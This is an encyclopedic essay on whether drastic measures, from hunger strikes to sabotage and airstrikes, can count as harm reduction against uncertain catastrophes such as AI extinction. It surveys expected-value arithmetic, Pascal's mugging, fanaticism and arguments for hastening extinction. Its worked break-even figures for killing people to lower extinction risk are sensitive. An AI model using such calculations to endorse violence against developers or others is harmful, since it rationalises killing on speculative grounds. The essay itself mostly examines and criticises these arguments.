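# Justifying drastic measures as harm reduction when catastrophic risks are uncertain

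## What is a drastic measure, and what is claimed when it is called harm reduction?

Some people argue that a person or government may break a serious moral or legal prohibition when doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. They grant that the act does harm, but hold that it does less harm than the catastrophe would, and so reduces harm on balance. Versions of this argument appear in the ethics of war, the criminal law of necessity and radical environmentalism. Since 2025, people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity have also been debating it.

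A drastic measure is an act or policy that breaks a normally binding moral or legal prohibition, or imposes severe and hard-to-reverse harm, to prevent something worse. The category includes both a protester blocking a doorway and a state bombing its neighbour, and a reason that justifies the first may be far too weak to justify the second.

### From hunger strikes to preventive strikes

In a hunger strike, the person who acts also bears the harm. On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to demand that the company halt its work. He went 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, according to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded. A hunger strike usually breaks no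 law, so it counts as drastic only because it endangers the striker's health. People also disagree about how gentle it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive and violent but made an exception for fasts of moral pressure.

In the most widely accepted account, by the American philosopher John Rawls, civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy, and the people who commit it accept the legal consequences. According to *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls meant the theory for a nearly just democracy in which some serious injustices remain. The door blockades at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fit the description fairly well. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants a permanent international ban on AI as capable as human beings, blocked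 the entrance several times and then welcomed their trial as a chance to put the threat of extinction before a jury.

People disagree about how to classify property damage. Authorities, much of the public and many scholars treat any damage to property as violence. Some theorists put it in a separate category, and others count minor, clearly symbolic damage as non-violent, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cone of a warhead. Theorists class sabotage, leaks and riots as uncivil disobedience, which is principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive. This ordering is based on the kind of act and only loosely matches the amount of harm. A lawful strike by ambulance workers, or a roadblock on an important highway, can hurt more people than minor vandalism.

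The most drastic measures involve violence against people. Theodore Kaczynski, whom a US court sentenced to life in prison in 1998, justified nearly twenty years of attacks by arguing that modern technology had to be destroyed before it brought disaster on humanity (Abrams 2026, *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*). The man accused of attacking the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026 had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race.

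Governments can also take drastic measures. Emergency powers temporarily suspend ordinary liberties through curfews, quarantine or detention without trial. A preventive strike attacks another country's means of doing harm before any attack from that country is imminent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, proposed something close to this in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, which states would enforce by airstrike on a rogue data centre if they had to. Critics took this as a call for violence. Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, answers that any strictly enforced treaty has force behind it as a last resort, and that supporting one is different from calling for lawless violence. Yudkowsky replied that politics rests on force and that a writer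 should acknowledge it, in a response reproduced in the post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. The definition of a drastic measure covers severe harm as well as lawbreaking because even a lawful airstrike kills people.

### Harm reduction in public health

The phrase "harm reduction" comes from work with people who use drugs. *What is Harm Reduction?*, an April 2010 position statement by the International Harm Reduction Association, applies it to policies and programmes that aim mainly to reduce the damage drug use does, without necessarily reducing drug use itself. Needle exchange is the usual example. People who inject drugs often share needles, which spreads HIV and hepatitis C. A needle programme hands out sterile ones without requiring anyone to stop injecting, so fewer people catch these infections even though injecting continues. The first programme opened in the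 1980s in response to HIV, and 93 countries now have them, according to Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?*.

Needle exchange has sometimes meant breaking the law, so lawbreaking alone does not separate public-health harm reduction from a drastic measure. *ai security is harm reduction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes how the Philadelphia chapter of the AIDS activist group ACT UP gave out clean needles in the early 1990s, when the law treated them as drug paraphernalia. The city got an exemption after many arrests and a legal battle.

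The post applies the public-health idea to AI quite faithfully. Its author disapproves of AI systems that improve themselves but expects companies to build them anyway, and so works on making them secure because the harm "may as well be less". A commenter worries that the companies go ahead only because they expect other people to limit the damage, which closely resembles the old complaint that clean needles condone drug use.

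The Canadian Centre on Substance Abuse's *Harm Reduction* (2008) notes that a broad definition of harm reduction includes even police enforcement and abstinence programmes, since they too ultimately aim to reduce harm. King (2020), in *Harm Reduction*, points out that speed limits, pensions and a pre-emptive strike on a hostile neighbour's military bases would also qualify. In King's view, needle exchange and similar programmes serve people who are stigmatised and badly off, and were never really attempts to minimise total harm. By that measure, they would probably compare poorly with other uses of the same money.

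### What changes when other people bear the harm

Someone who describes sabotage or an airstrike as harm reduction is using the phrase in the broad sense of accepting a smaller harm to avert a larger one. A needle exchange mainly protects the people who receive the needles, whereas most drastic measures harm some people to spare others. Public-health programmes can also harm third parties. King points out that a supervised injection site may lower property values nearby, and argues that supporters leave such losses out of their assessments mostly by choice. But these losses are a side effect of the site, while an attack on a laboratory works, if it works at all, through the damage it does.

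The targets of a drastic measure also have not consented to it, whereas people who use drugs can refuse a needle. The International Harm Reduction Association describes its methods as "facilitative rather than coercive" and wants people who use drugs to take part in the decisions that affect them. Even when people agree to receive help, the quality of their consent can be doubtful. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* argues that people who wrongly believe abstinence is impossible may not be choosing freely when a study offers them heroin. The Association's statement also opposes the deliberate harms that drug users suffer in the name of drug prevention, which have much the same structure as a drastic measure. *Harm reduction in the USA* gives the approach two basic components, pragmatism and respect for the human rights of people who use drugs. Calling a drastic measure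 harm reduction keeps the pragmatism but leaves open whether the rights of its targets are respected.

It also matters how certain the benefit is. Researchers can measure the benefit of needle exchange, though the results are less clear than advocates suggest. Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, reviewed thirteen systematic reviews. The only pooled estimate for HIV, from ten studies, put transmission 34% lower among people with more exposure to the programmes, but the confidence interval just included no effect (ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.01). The higher-quality studies alone showed a 58% reduction. Results for hepatitis C were mixed. Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024), in *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, found sufficient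 evidence to support the programmes, but rated most of the 33 reviews they examined as low or critically low in quality.

In the 1990s, studies in Montreal and Vancouver found a higher risk of HIV infection among people who used needle exchange programmes. Later reviewers suggested that the programmes had attracted the people at greatest risk and had given each of them too few needles. After the programmes expanded, follow-up studies found no such increase. Explaining the early results took years of repeated studies, even for a measure that anyone could try, watch and adjust. A measure against human extinction cannot be tested this way. If the catastrophe never comes, it will be hard to tell whether the measure prevented it or whether it was never going to happen. Even in drug policy, Weatherburn (2009) argues in *Dilemmas in harm minimization*, many harms and benefits cannot be measured,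 and which of them matter most is a political judgement.

### Catastrophe, probability and constraints

The argument for drastic measures depends on the size of the harm they are meant to prevent. A global catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity. Governments have begun to treat this possibility as an administrative matter. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes a US Senate bill covering events that could significantly harm, set back or destroy civilization at the global scale. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has required federal officials to coordinate an assessment of such risk.

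An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it might not be existential, because the survivors might rebuild. A permanent loss of control over the future could be existential even if most people lived through it, and Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the lasting disempowerment of nearly all humans by AI in this way. Carlsmith starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and admits that the meaning of "potential" is unclear. It might mean the best future still open to humanity, or the average value of humanity's possible futures, weighted by their probability. An event that rules out an excellent but very improbable future is an existential catastrophe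 under the first meaning but may hardly matter under the second.

Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the study of existential risk to a transhumanist first wave, which hoped to transform humanity through technology, and a second wave based on longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to the value of the far future. Someone who shares neither outlook can still think extinction would be terrible because it would kill everyone now alive, but they will count the loss as smaller.

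Probability raises a separate difficulty. In the strict sense, risk means that somebody can give well-grounded odds, as with dice or, roughly, HIV infection from a shared needle, whereas under deep uncertainty nobody can. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. That estimate rests on an informed person's judgement rather than a record of past cases, and Franzen worries far more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

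Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on the value of outcomes. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Moral prohibitions on such acts, such as the one on killing innocent people, are called constraints. Some deontologists think constraints are absolute, while others allow that a constraint may give way, especially when nothing else would avoid a catastrophe (McNaughton and Rawling 2011, *Deontological ethics*).

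### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument for a given measure runs as follows:

1. The catastrophe would be vast.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. The measure would lower that probability.
4. Nothing milder would do so.
5. The harm the measure does is smaller than the expected harm it averts.

Therefore the measure is justified.

People who accept the first two premises reach very different conclusions about what to do. Reichstadter concluded, at the time, that the emergency called for a public hunger strike, and wrote during it, "Let us act as if this emergency is real" (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Shapira believes that extinction is an urgent risk and rejects lawless violence. Even a strong belief in the danger doesn't determine which measure to take. That depends on the later premises, which concern the measure itself.

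The third premise is a causal claim about how companies, governments and the public would react. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay from within the movement that fears AI, denies this premise and argues that violence against developers would increase the danger, partly because it would move the contest from ideas to physical force, where states and corporations are far stronger. If that is right, the argument for violence fails however bad extinction would be. The fourth premise requires comparing the measure with every gentler alternative, including those nobody has seriously tried. It corresponds to the requirement of necessity in law and in the ethics of defence. The fifth is a claim of proportionality. "Expected" harm means harm weighted by its probability, so the measure is credited only with the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe, which may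 be tiny even when that probability is large.

Even if all five premises are true of a measure, concluding that it is justified requires a further principle, that an act is justified when it prevents more expected harm than it causes and nothing milder would work. A consequentialist will accept something very like this, provided that the calculation includes every effect of the act. A deontologist who regards the constraint on killing as absolute can accept all five premises and still consider a measure that involves killing wrong. One who allows exceptions to prevent a catastrophe has to say whether a chance of preventing it is enough. The premises also leave open who is acting. A principle that permits a parliament to order an airstrike does not necessarily permit a private citizen to carry one out on the basis of the same calculation.

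## How does the expected-value argument for drastic measures work?

The fifth premise compares the harm a measure does with the expected harm it averts. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an act with n possible outcomes, where p stands for an outcome's probability and v for its value:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

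*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) describes the orthodox theory of rational choice, in which a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value.

The sum becomes simpler if we count only lives and give every life the same value. Let N be the number of people the catastrophe would kill, r the amount by which the measure lowers its probability, and h the number of people the measure itself kills. Then:

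net expected lives saved = N × r − h

About 8 billion people are alive today, so for human extinction N is 8 billion. A measure certain to kill one person breaks even when 8 billion × r equals 1, so r is 1.25 in 10 billion. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the measure would only have to lower it to 9.9999999875%. A measure that kills a thousand people would have to cut the risk by 1.25 in 10 million, which is still too small a change for anyone to observe.

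The argument seems powerful to people who accept it because, once they grant that the measure helps at all, almost any plausible figure for r seems enough.

But a positive total isn't enough, because under the theory people should choose the best available option. Suppose a measure kills one person and cuts the risk by 1 in a billion, for a net gain of seven expected lives. A lawful campaign that kills nobody and cuts the risk by only 0.9 in a billion would save 7.2 expected lives, so it is the better choice. The fourth premise, that nothing milder would work, is therefore part of the calculation even for someone who recognises no constraints on killing.

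### Counting people who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value of reducing existential risk if those lives count. He considered a future in which civilisation spreads through space and runs human-like minds on computers, with room for at least 10⁵⁴ years of conscious life. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, which is lower than his own figures imply. A 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ years, multiplied by a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰, is 10³² years, or about 10³⁰ lives of a century each.

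*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a more modest future, which has the same effect. Its best case is a billion years with 10 billion people alive at any time, or 10¹⁷ lives of a hundred years. Counting these lives makes little practical difference for a measure that kills one person, since the threshold was already minute, but it makes a large difference for mass killing. If only people now alive count, a measure that kills a billion of them must lower the risk of extinction by 12.5 percentage points to break even. If all 10¹⁷ potential lives count, a reduction of 1 in 100 million is enough.

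The result depends heavily on whether the sum includes people who may never exist. On person-affecting views, we are permitted to create people who would have good lives but, other things being equal, have no duty to. Someone who holds such a view will count the 8 billion deaths but probably won't count the absence of later generations as a further loss of trillions of lives.

Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, argues against every version of the person-affecting view. The problem arises in choices that affect who is born. Narrow versions let a couple have a child with a fairly good life when they could have had a different child with a much better one, while wide versions forbid this. For each type, Thornley describes a case in which its defenders must accept at least one of three unattractive conclusions, and takes this to support more work on preventing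 extinction.

Even if future people do count, extinction is not necessarily the worse outcome. Da Silva argues that large enough gains for the present generation could offset the loss of potential happiness, so plausible consequentialist theories would sometimes favour earlier extinction. Handfield, in *A good exit*, expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species rather than prolonging it, leaving the last generations with only their own attachments and projects as reasons to continue. These arguments concern the value given to extinction, so they affect the first premise but not the formula.

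### When a measure may raise the risk

So far r has been a known, favourable change. In practice a measure may backfire, so r has to be an average over the good and bad results. The following invented figures show how much this matters.

A hypothetical measure would kill 100 people. It has a 10% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a 30% chance of raising it by 0.05 points, and a 60% chance of leaving it unchanged. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected gain is 0.10 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 800,000 lives. The expected loss is 0.30 × 0.0005 × 8 billion, or 1,200,000 lives. The expected net loss is 400,000 lives, plus the 100 people the measure would kill directly.

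Someone who thinks only about the hoped-for effect will weigh 800,000 lives against 100 and feel certain. The size of the catastrophe can't make up for doubt about the plan, though they may feel that it does, because the number of lives at stake multiplies the possible gain and the possible loss alike. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake instead of 8 billion, the same measure loses 5 trillion lives in expectation. Changing the stakes would turn this expected loss into a gain only if extinction counted as a benefit.

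Large stakes make the direct harm relatively less important. In this example, the 100 deaths hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether the measure raises or lowers the risk on average. If the chance of backfiring fell from 30% to just under 20% and everything else stayed the same, the measure would have the better expected outcome. People who agree about how bad extinction would be can therefore still disagree about whether a drastic measure is justified, and many consequentialists reject drastic acts by individuals because they expect such acts to backfire. The example also assumes that someone can tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance, which becomes doubtful when probabilities are tiny or unknown.

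### Theories of value that favour destroying the world

A critic can also accept the arithmetic and ask what else it would justify. Utilitarianism is the consequentialist view that only well-being has value in itself. In its traditional form, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that ethics would be clearer if we demanded the least avoidable suffering for all rather than the greatest happiness.

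In his short 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart argued against negative utilitarianism by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people go on living, some of them will certainly suffer before they die. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so a negative utilitarian must say the ruler has a duty to use it, though we would all think that wicked. Smart conceded that the example does not quite work against Popper, who also held two other principles, tolerance of the tolerant and opposition to tyranny. A "benevolent world-exploder" might count as a tyrant. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong mainly because it leads to misery in the long run, and the explosion would leave no one to suffer that misery.

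This appears to be an objection to a theory of value, and anyone who also gives weight to happiness can reply that the ruler would destroy a great deal of it. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that this reply is weaker than it seems. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace us with new beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the new beings suffered more than we do, so long as their extra happiness outweighed the extra suffering. Negative utilitarianism would forbid the replacement in that case. Knutsson finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to produce more happiness.

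Defenders of either theory can reply that such an act would almost never have the best results in practice. For example, sentient life might evolve again and suffer, and people who want to reduce suffering have strong practical reasons to cooperate with those who want humanity to continue. Defenders can also recommend that people train themselves never to consider mass killing. Knutsson accepts that these considerations matter but denies that such training answers the objection, because the killing would still be right by the theory's standard whenever it had the best results.

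Knutsson concludes that the problem of world destruction gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, because both face it. This does not amount to a defence of destroying the world, but it does suggest that changing the theory of value will not remove the problem by itself, since the two theories differ about what is valuable and still both imply that killing everyone would be right in some circumstances. They share the rule that an act is right whenever its total results are best, and the argument for drastic measures needs a similar rule to get from its five premises to its conclusion. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to repair negative utilitarianism by replacing its focus on pleasure and pain with a theory of value based on needs, so that it no longer requires the end of all sentient life.

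### Caution that points towards extinction

In a 2024 paper in *The Monist*, Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion by granting longtermists their theory of value and their optimism about the future, and changing only the rule for choosing under uncertainty. Pettigrew compares doing nothing with giving money to one of two imaginary charities. One works for a long, happy future and lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount.

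Expected value clearly favours the first charity. By Pettigrew's estimate, the donation adds about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation, while saving a hundred young children with the same money would add about seven thousand years of ordinary life. But many people prefer 49 units of something good for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected value. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, treats that preference as rational. It gives each outcome a weight that depends on how the outcome ranks as well as how probable it is:

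weight of outcome x = R(probability of x or better) − R(probability of better than x)

The function R describes a person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the weights equal the probabilities. If R(p) is p raised to a power greater than 1, bad outcomes get extra weight. Pettigrew uses a power of about 1.5, which fits someone who would accept roughly 35 guaranteed units in place of that even chance of 100. The last column below applies this power to the model's starting probabilities.

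| Future | Value, in years of extremely happy life | Probability | Weight for the risk-averse person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

This person gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, even though the happy one is a hundred times as probable. Extinction would prevent both futures, so this person ranks the charity that hastens extinction first, doing nothing second, and the charity that prevents extinction last. Multiplying all the values by the same factor doesn't change this ranking, so increasing the number of people in both futures by the same factor doesn't change it either.

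The result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but it depends on what the best future contains. If art, science and other achievements multiplied the value of that future by more than about 2.5, someone with a power of 1.5 would switch back to preventing extinction. With a power of 1.6, even a factor of 8 would not be enough to make them switch.

Pettigrew then argues that people who are comfortable with risk should choose this way too. In one example, a mountaineer leading a roped party of eight must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone whose decision may harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too. Pettigrew expects many readers to think the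 conclusion refutes longtermists' theory of value or consequentialism, and is undecided about which lesson to draw.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the mountaineering case differently. They argue that the leader should turn back because going on would expose companions to a serious risk of harm that they haven't agreed to. Their explanation also covers the case of a patient who consents to a risky but beneficial operation. Most people think the surgeon may operate without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general, whereas Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid it.

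They add that the principle becomes unworkable when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a merely satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, the principle implies that she should have made the other choice, because the cautious child's attitude to risk supports waiting and the other child's supports the gamble.

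Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, identifies a related problem. Respecting people's attitudes to risk plausibly means evaluating each person's prospects by that person's own standards and then combining the results. But someone who will exist only in some outcomes has no such prospects across all of them, so there is nothing to combine. This kind of respect also conflicts with consequentialism. Swapping two people's prizes in a lottery can give each of them odds they prefer without changing the total, whichever ticket is drawn, so someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to make the swap.

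These objections count against the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people, but not against Pettigrew's weaker conclusion, which concerns people who are risk-averse themselves. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond to that conclusion by arguing that hastening extinction is a bad way to avoid a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it would be better to make that future less likely by working against permanent tyranny or war. Voluntary extinction is also unrealistic. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that it would need every person's cooperation. Any realistic attempt would therefore involve violence or disaster, which would probably leave survivors in a worse world and make a long miserable future more likely.

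This last reply denies a causal premise. The equivalent reply to the argument for drastic measures is that the measure would not lower the risk. The reply succeeds even if Pettigrew is right about value and caution, so it seems the strongest of the replies, though it relies on a forecast.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe an odd result of the risk-weighted method. In their example, two inhabited planets have a 30% chance of both becoming miserable and a 70% chance of both flourishing. Each planet is worth −100 if miserable, 100 if flourishing and 0 if empty. Using R(p) = p², a cautious person would prefer both planets to be empty. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a 50% chance of being able to prevent civilisation on the other planet too, and then die out either way. Waiting might spare the other planet a gamble this person would reject, yet it scores −15.5, while dying out now scores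 −2. They leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon the theory.

Pettigrew's model matters for drastic measures mainly because it shows a weakness in appeals to caution. If some possible futures are worse than extinction, guarding against the worst case need not mean guarding against extinction. Anyone who makes the common argument that we must guard against the worst case when survival is at stake therefore has to explain why those futures matter less.

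### Trading the risk of extinction against the risk of extreme suffering

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers those worse futures without relying on any form of utilitarianism. They involve severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth, which might occur if, for instance, a cruel civilisation spread through space. The analysis starts from the principles that exposing people to a risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is extreme, when they have not consented, when somebody else gets the benefit, and when the benefit removes nothing bad. For example, we may drive a little too fast to get an injured stranger to hospital, at some extra danger to pedestrians, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

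Efforts to secure a vast and happy future can have all of these faults. The people who would suffer if things went badly are probably not the people who would have flourished if things had gone well, since such different histories would produce different populations. Some people would therefore suffer for the sake of a chance that others would be happy. Knutsson sees nothing bad in a lifeless planet and does not count the absence of future happiness as a disaster. On this view, deaths in an involuntary extinction count in the same way as deaths in any other mass killing or disaster, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them.

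Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. Preventing great wars would qualify. Taken strictly, the rule might exclude almost everything, because any success in keeping humanity alive makes future suffering possible, so much depends on how many exceptions "generally" allows. Someone who thinks great happiness can compensate for suffering will also reject the rule in some cases.

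Unlike Pettigrew, who changes the weights in the sum, Knutsson denies that a favourable sum is enough to justify the risk, because a larger benefit to some people does not by itself justify exposing others to extreme suffering without their consent. This challenges the step from the fifth premise to the conclusion. Knutsson considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for suffering on this scale, especially escalating war between powers with advanced technology. An attack that lowered the probability of extinction but made such a war more likely would therefore fail Knutsson's test, even if it saved lives in expectation.

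## What if the probability of catastrophe is tiny or unknown?

An expected-value calculation treats a one-in-a-trillion chance the same way as a one-in-two chance. It can therefore favour sabotage that lowers the risk of extinction by only one in a billion. Many philosophers suspect that it is a mistake to let such a small chance determine what we should do.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this suspicion with a story. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The offer is now worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value. Greater scepticism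 wouldn't have helped, because the mugger could have promised more.

Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* describes a version closer to the argument for drastic measures. A stranger threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people unless you give up your wallet. Even if the chance that the stranger can and will do so is only one in a billion, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) removes the far-fetched claims. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, relying only on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday acts will affect it.

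One reply is that other remote possibilities cancel out the mugger's offer. Perhaps some other magician will reward Pascal just as richly for keeping the wallet. This reply works quite well for Pascal, who has no real evidence either way, but less well for sabotage, because people have some evidence about how governments and companies react to attacks, and that evidence may favour one side.

Fanaticism is the principle that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly save one person from malaria. The same donation to the second, which does speculative physics research, has a higher expected value because it has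 perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of eventually bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence.

Wilkinson intuitively favours the first but argues that we should give such intuitions little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

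### Why rejecting fanaticism is costly

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the alternatives to fanaticism also have serious drawbacks. In its example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, because the final ticket, though good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

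Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must do at least one of three things. It can approve of the whole series of trades, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. It can hold that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability, which they call timidity. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

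Timidity causes problems in rescue cases, though it may seem the natural choice. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer adjusts it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. That seems a clear improvement. The engineer makes a thousand adjustments of this kind, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. The machine now has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and otherwise saves nobody. Someone whose timidity applies to this case must say that the final machine is no better than the original, and therefore that at least one adjustment wasn't an improvement.

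Timid theories can also make a choice depend on events that it cannot affect. On some timid theories, the value of good outcomes approaches an upper limit. The value of helping people today then depends on how close the universe already is to that limit, and therefore on how well things went in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar point about ancient Egypt. It seems absurd that someone should need to study Egyptology before choosing between two charities.

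These arguments remain disputed. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind two of them, including the one about distant places, are inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions support it. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends a theory that rejects fanaticism.

Even if Wilkinson is right, we can conclude very little about sabotage. Fanaticism is the view that a small chance of a great gain is better than a certain modest one. It doesn't establish that a given act offers such a chance, or that the act is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. Beckstead and Thomas also compare how good prospects are, without committing to the view that people should always choose the best one. Their position is therefore compatible with constraints on what people may do, though how those constraints apply to risky acts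 is a separate problem.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

Most of us ignore tiny risks. Smith gives the example of someone who drives to the shops for a missing ingredient without considering the risk of a fatal accident. The simplest way to build this habit into decision theory is to choose a probability threshold, remove every outcome below it, and calculate expected value from the rest. Smith calls a risk that we may ignore in this way "de minimis". With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal keeps the wallet, and a would-be saboteur can no longer appeal to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity.

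But the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In Smith's example, someone wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. The wall has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing brown asbestos, which is equally harmful. If we ignore probabilities below a threshold of 1 in 15,000, we ignore both risks and drilling seems fine. If we instead describe the danger as "asbestos", its probability is 1 in 10,000, and we have to take it into account. Always using the most detailed description doesn't help, because with enough detail about the dust, every possible outcome would have a probability below the threshold and we would ignore them all.

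Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) finds the same problem when a risk affects many groups of people. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A village of 500 people might reasonably ignore it, but if every village in a country of 10 million does so, about ten people will die. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that we must therefore apply the threshold to all the risks the whole population will face over time, taken together. Nobody can calculate that, so the threshold no longer makes decisions simpler, which was its main attraction.

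Ignoring each person's small probabilities can lead a group to overlook both the harm and the good it may do. If each of a thousand activists taking drastic measures may ignore a small chance of killing a guard or provoking a crackdown, the group will ignore a large one. Likewise, each person in a lawful campaign may have a negligible chance of making the difference, even if the campaign has a good chance of success. A probability threshold high enough to exclude a lone saboteur's chance of success may also exclude an individual campaigner's. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugger, but Kosonen denies that it defeats the case for giving great weight to the far future.

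Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better kind of cutoff, though they do not endorse it. They group outcomes by value, rather than removing improbable ones individually, and use the extreme ends of the range only to break ties. An outcome counts as extremely bad if the chance of something at least that bad is below the threshold. This deals with the asbestos case, since the two kinds are equally harmful and together exceed the threshold. But the method is a form of timidity and has all its drawbacks.

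Smith has a further objection to any threshold based on probability alone. We may drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, at a very small risk of killing a pedestrian. We may not fire a revolver at an innocent person to get the same painkillers, even if we picked the gun at random from so many, with only one loaded, that the risk of killing the person is smaller still. Smith argues that the cases differ because a death on the drive would require something abnormal, such as brake failure, whereas firing the loaded gun would be as normal as firing any other. Smith therefore proposes a threshold based on abnormality. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against it.

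### When nobody can give a probability

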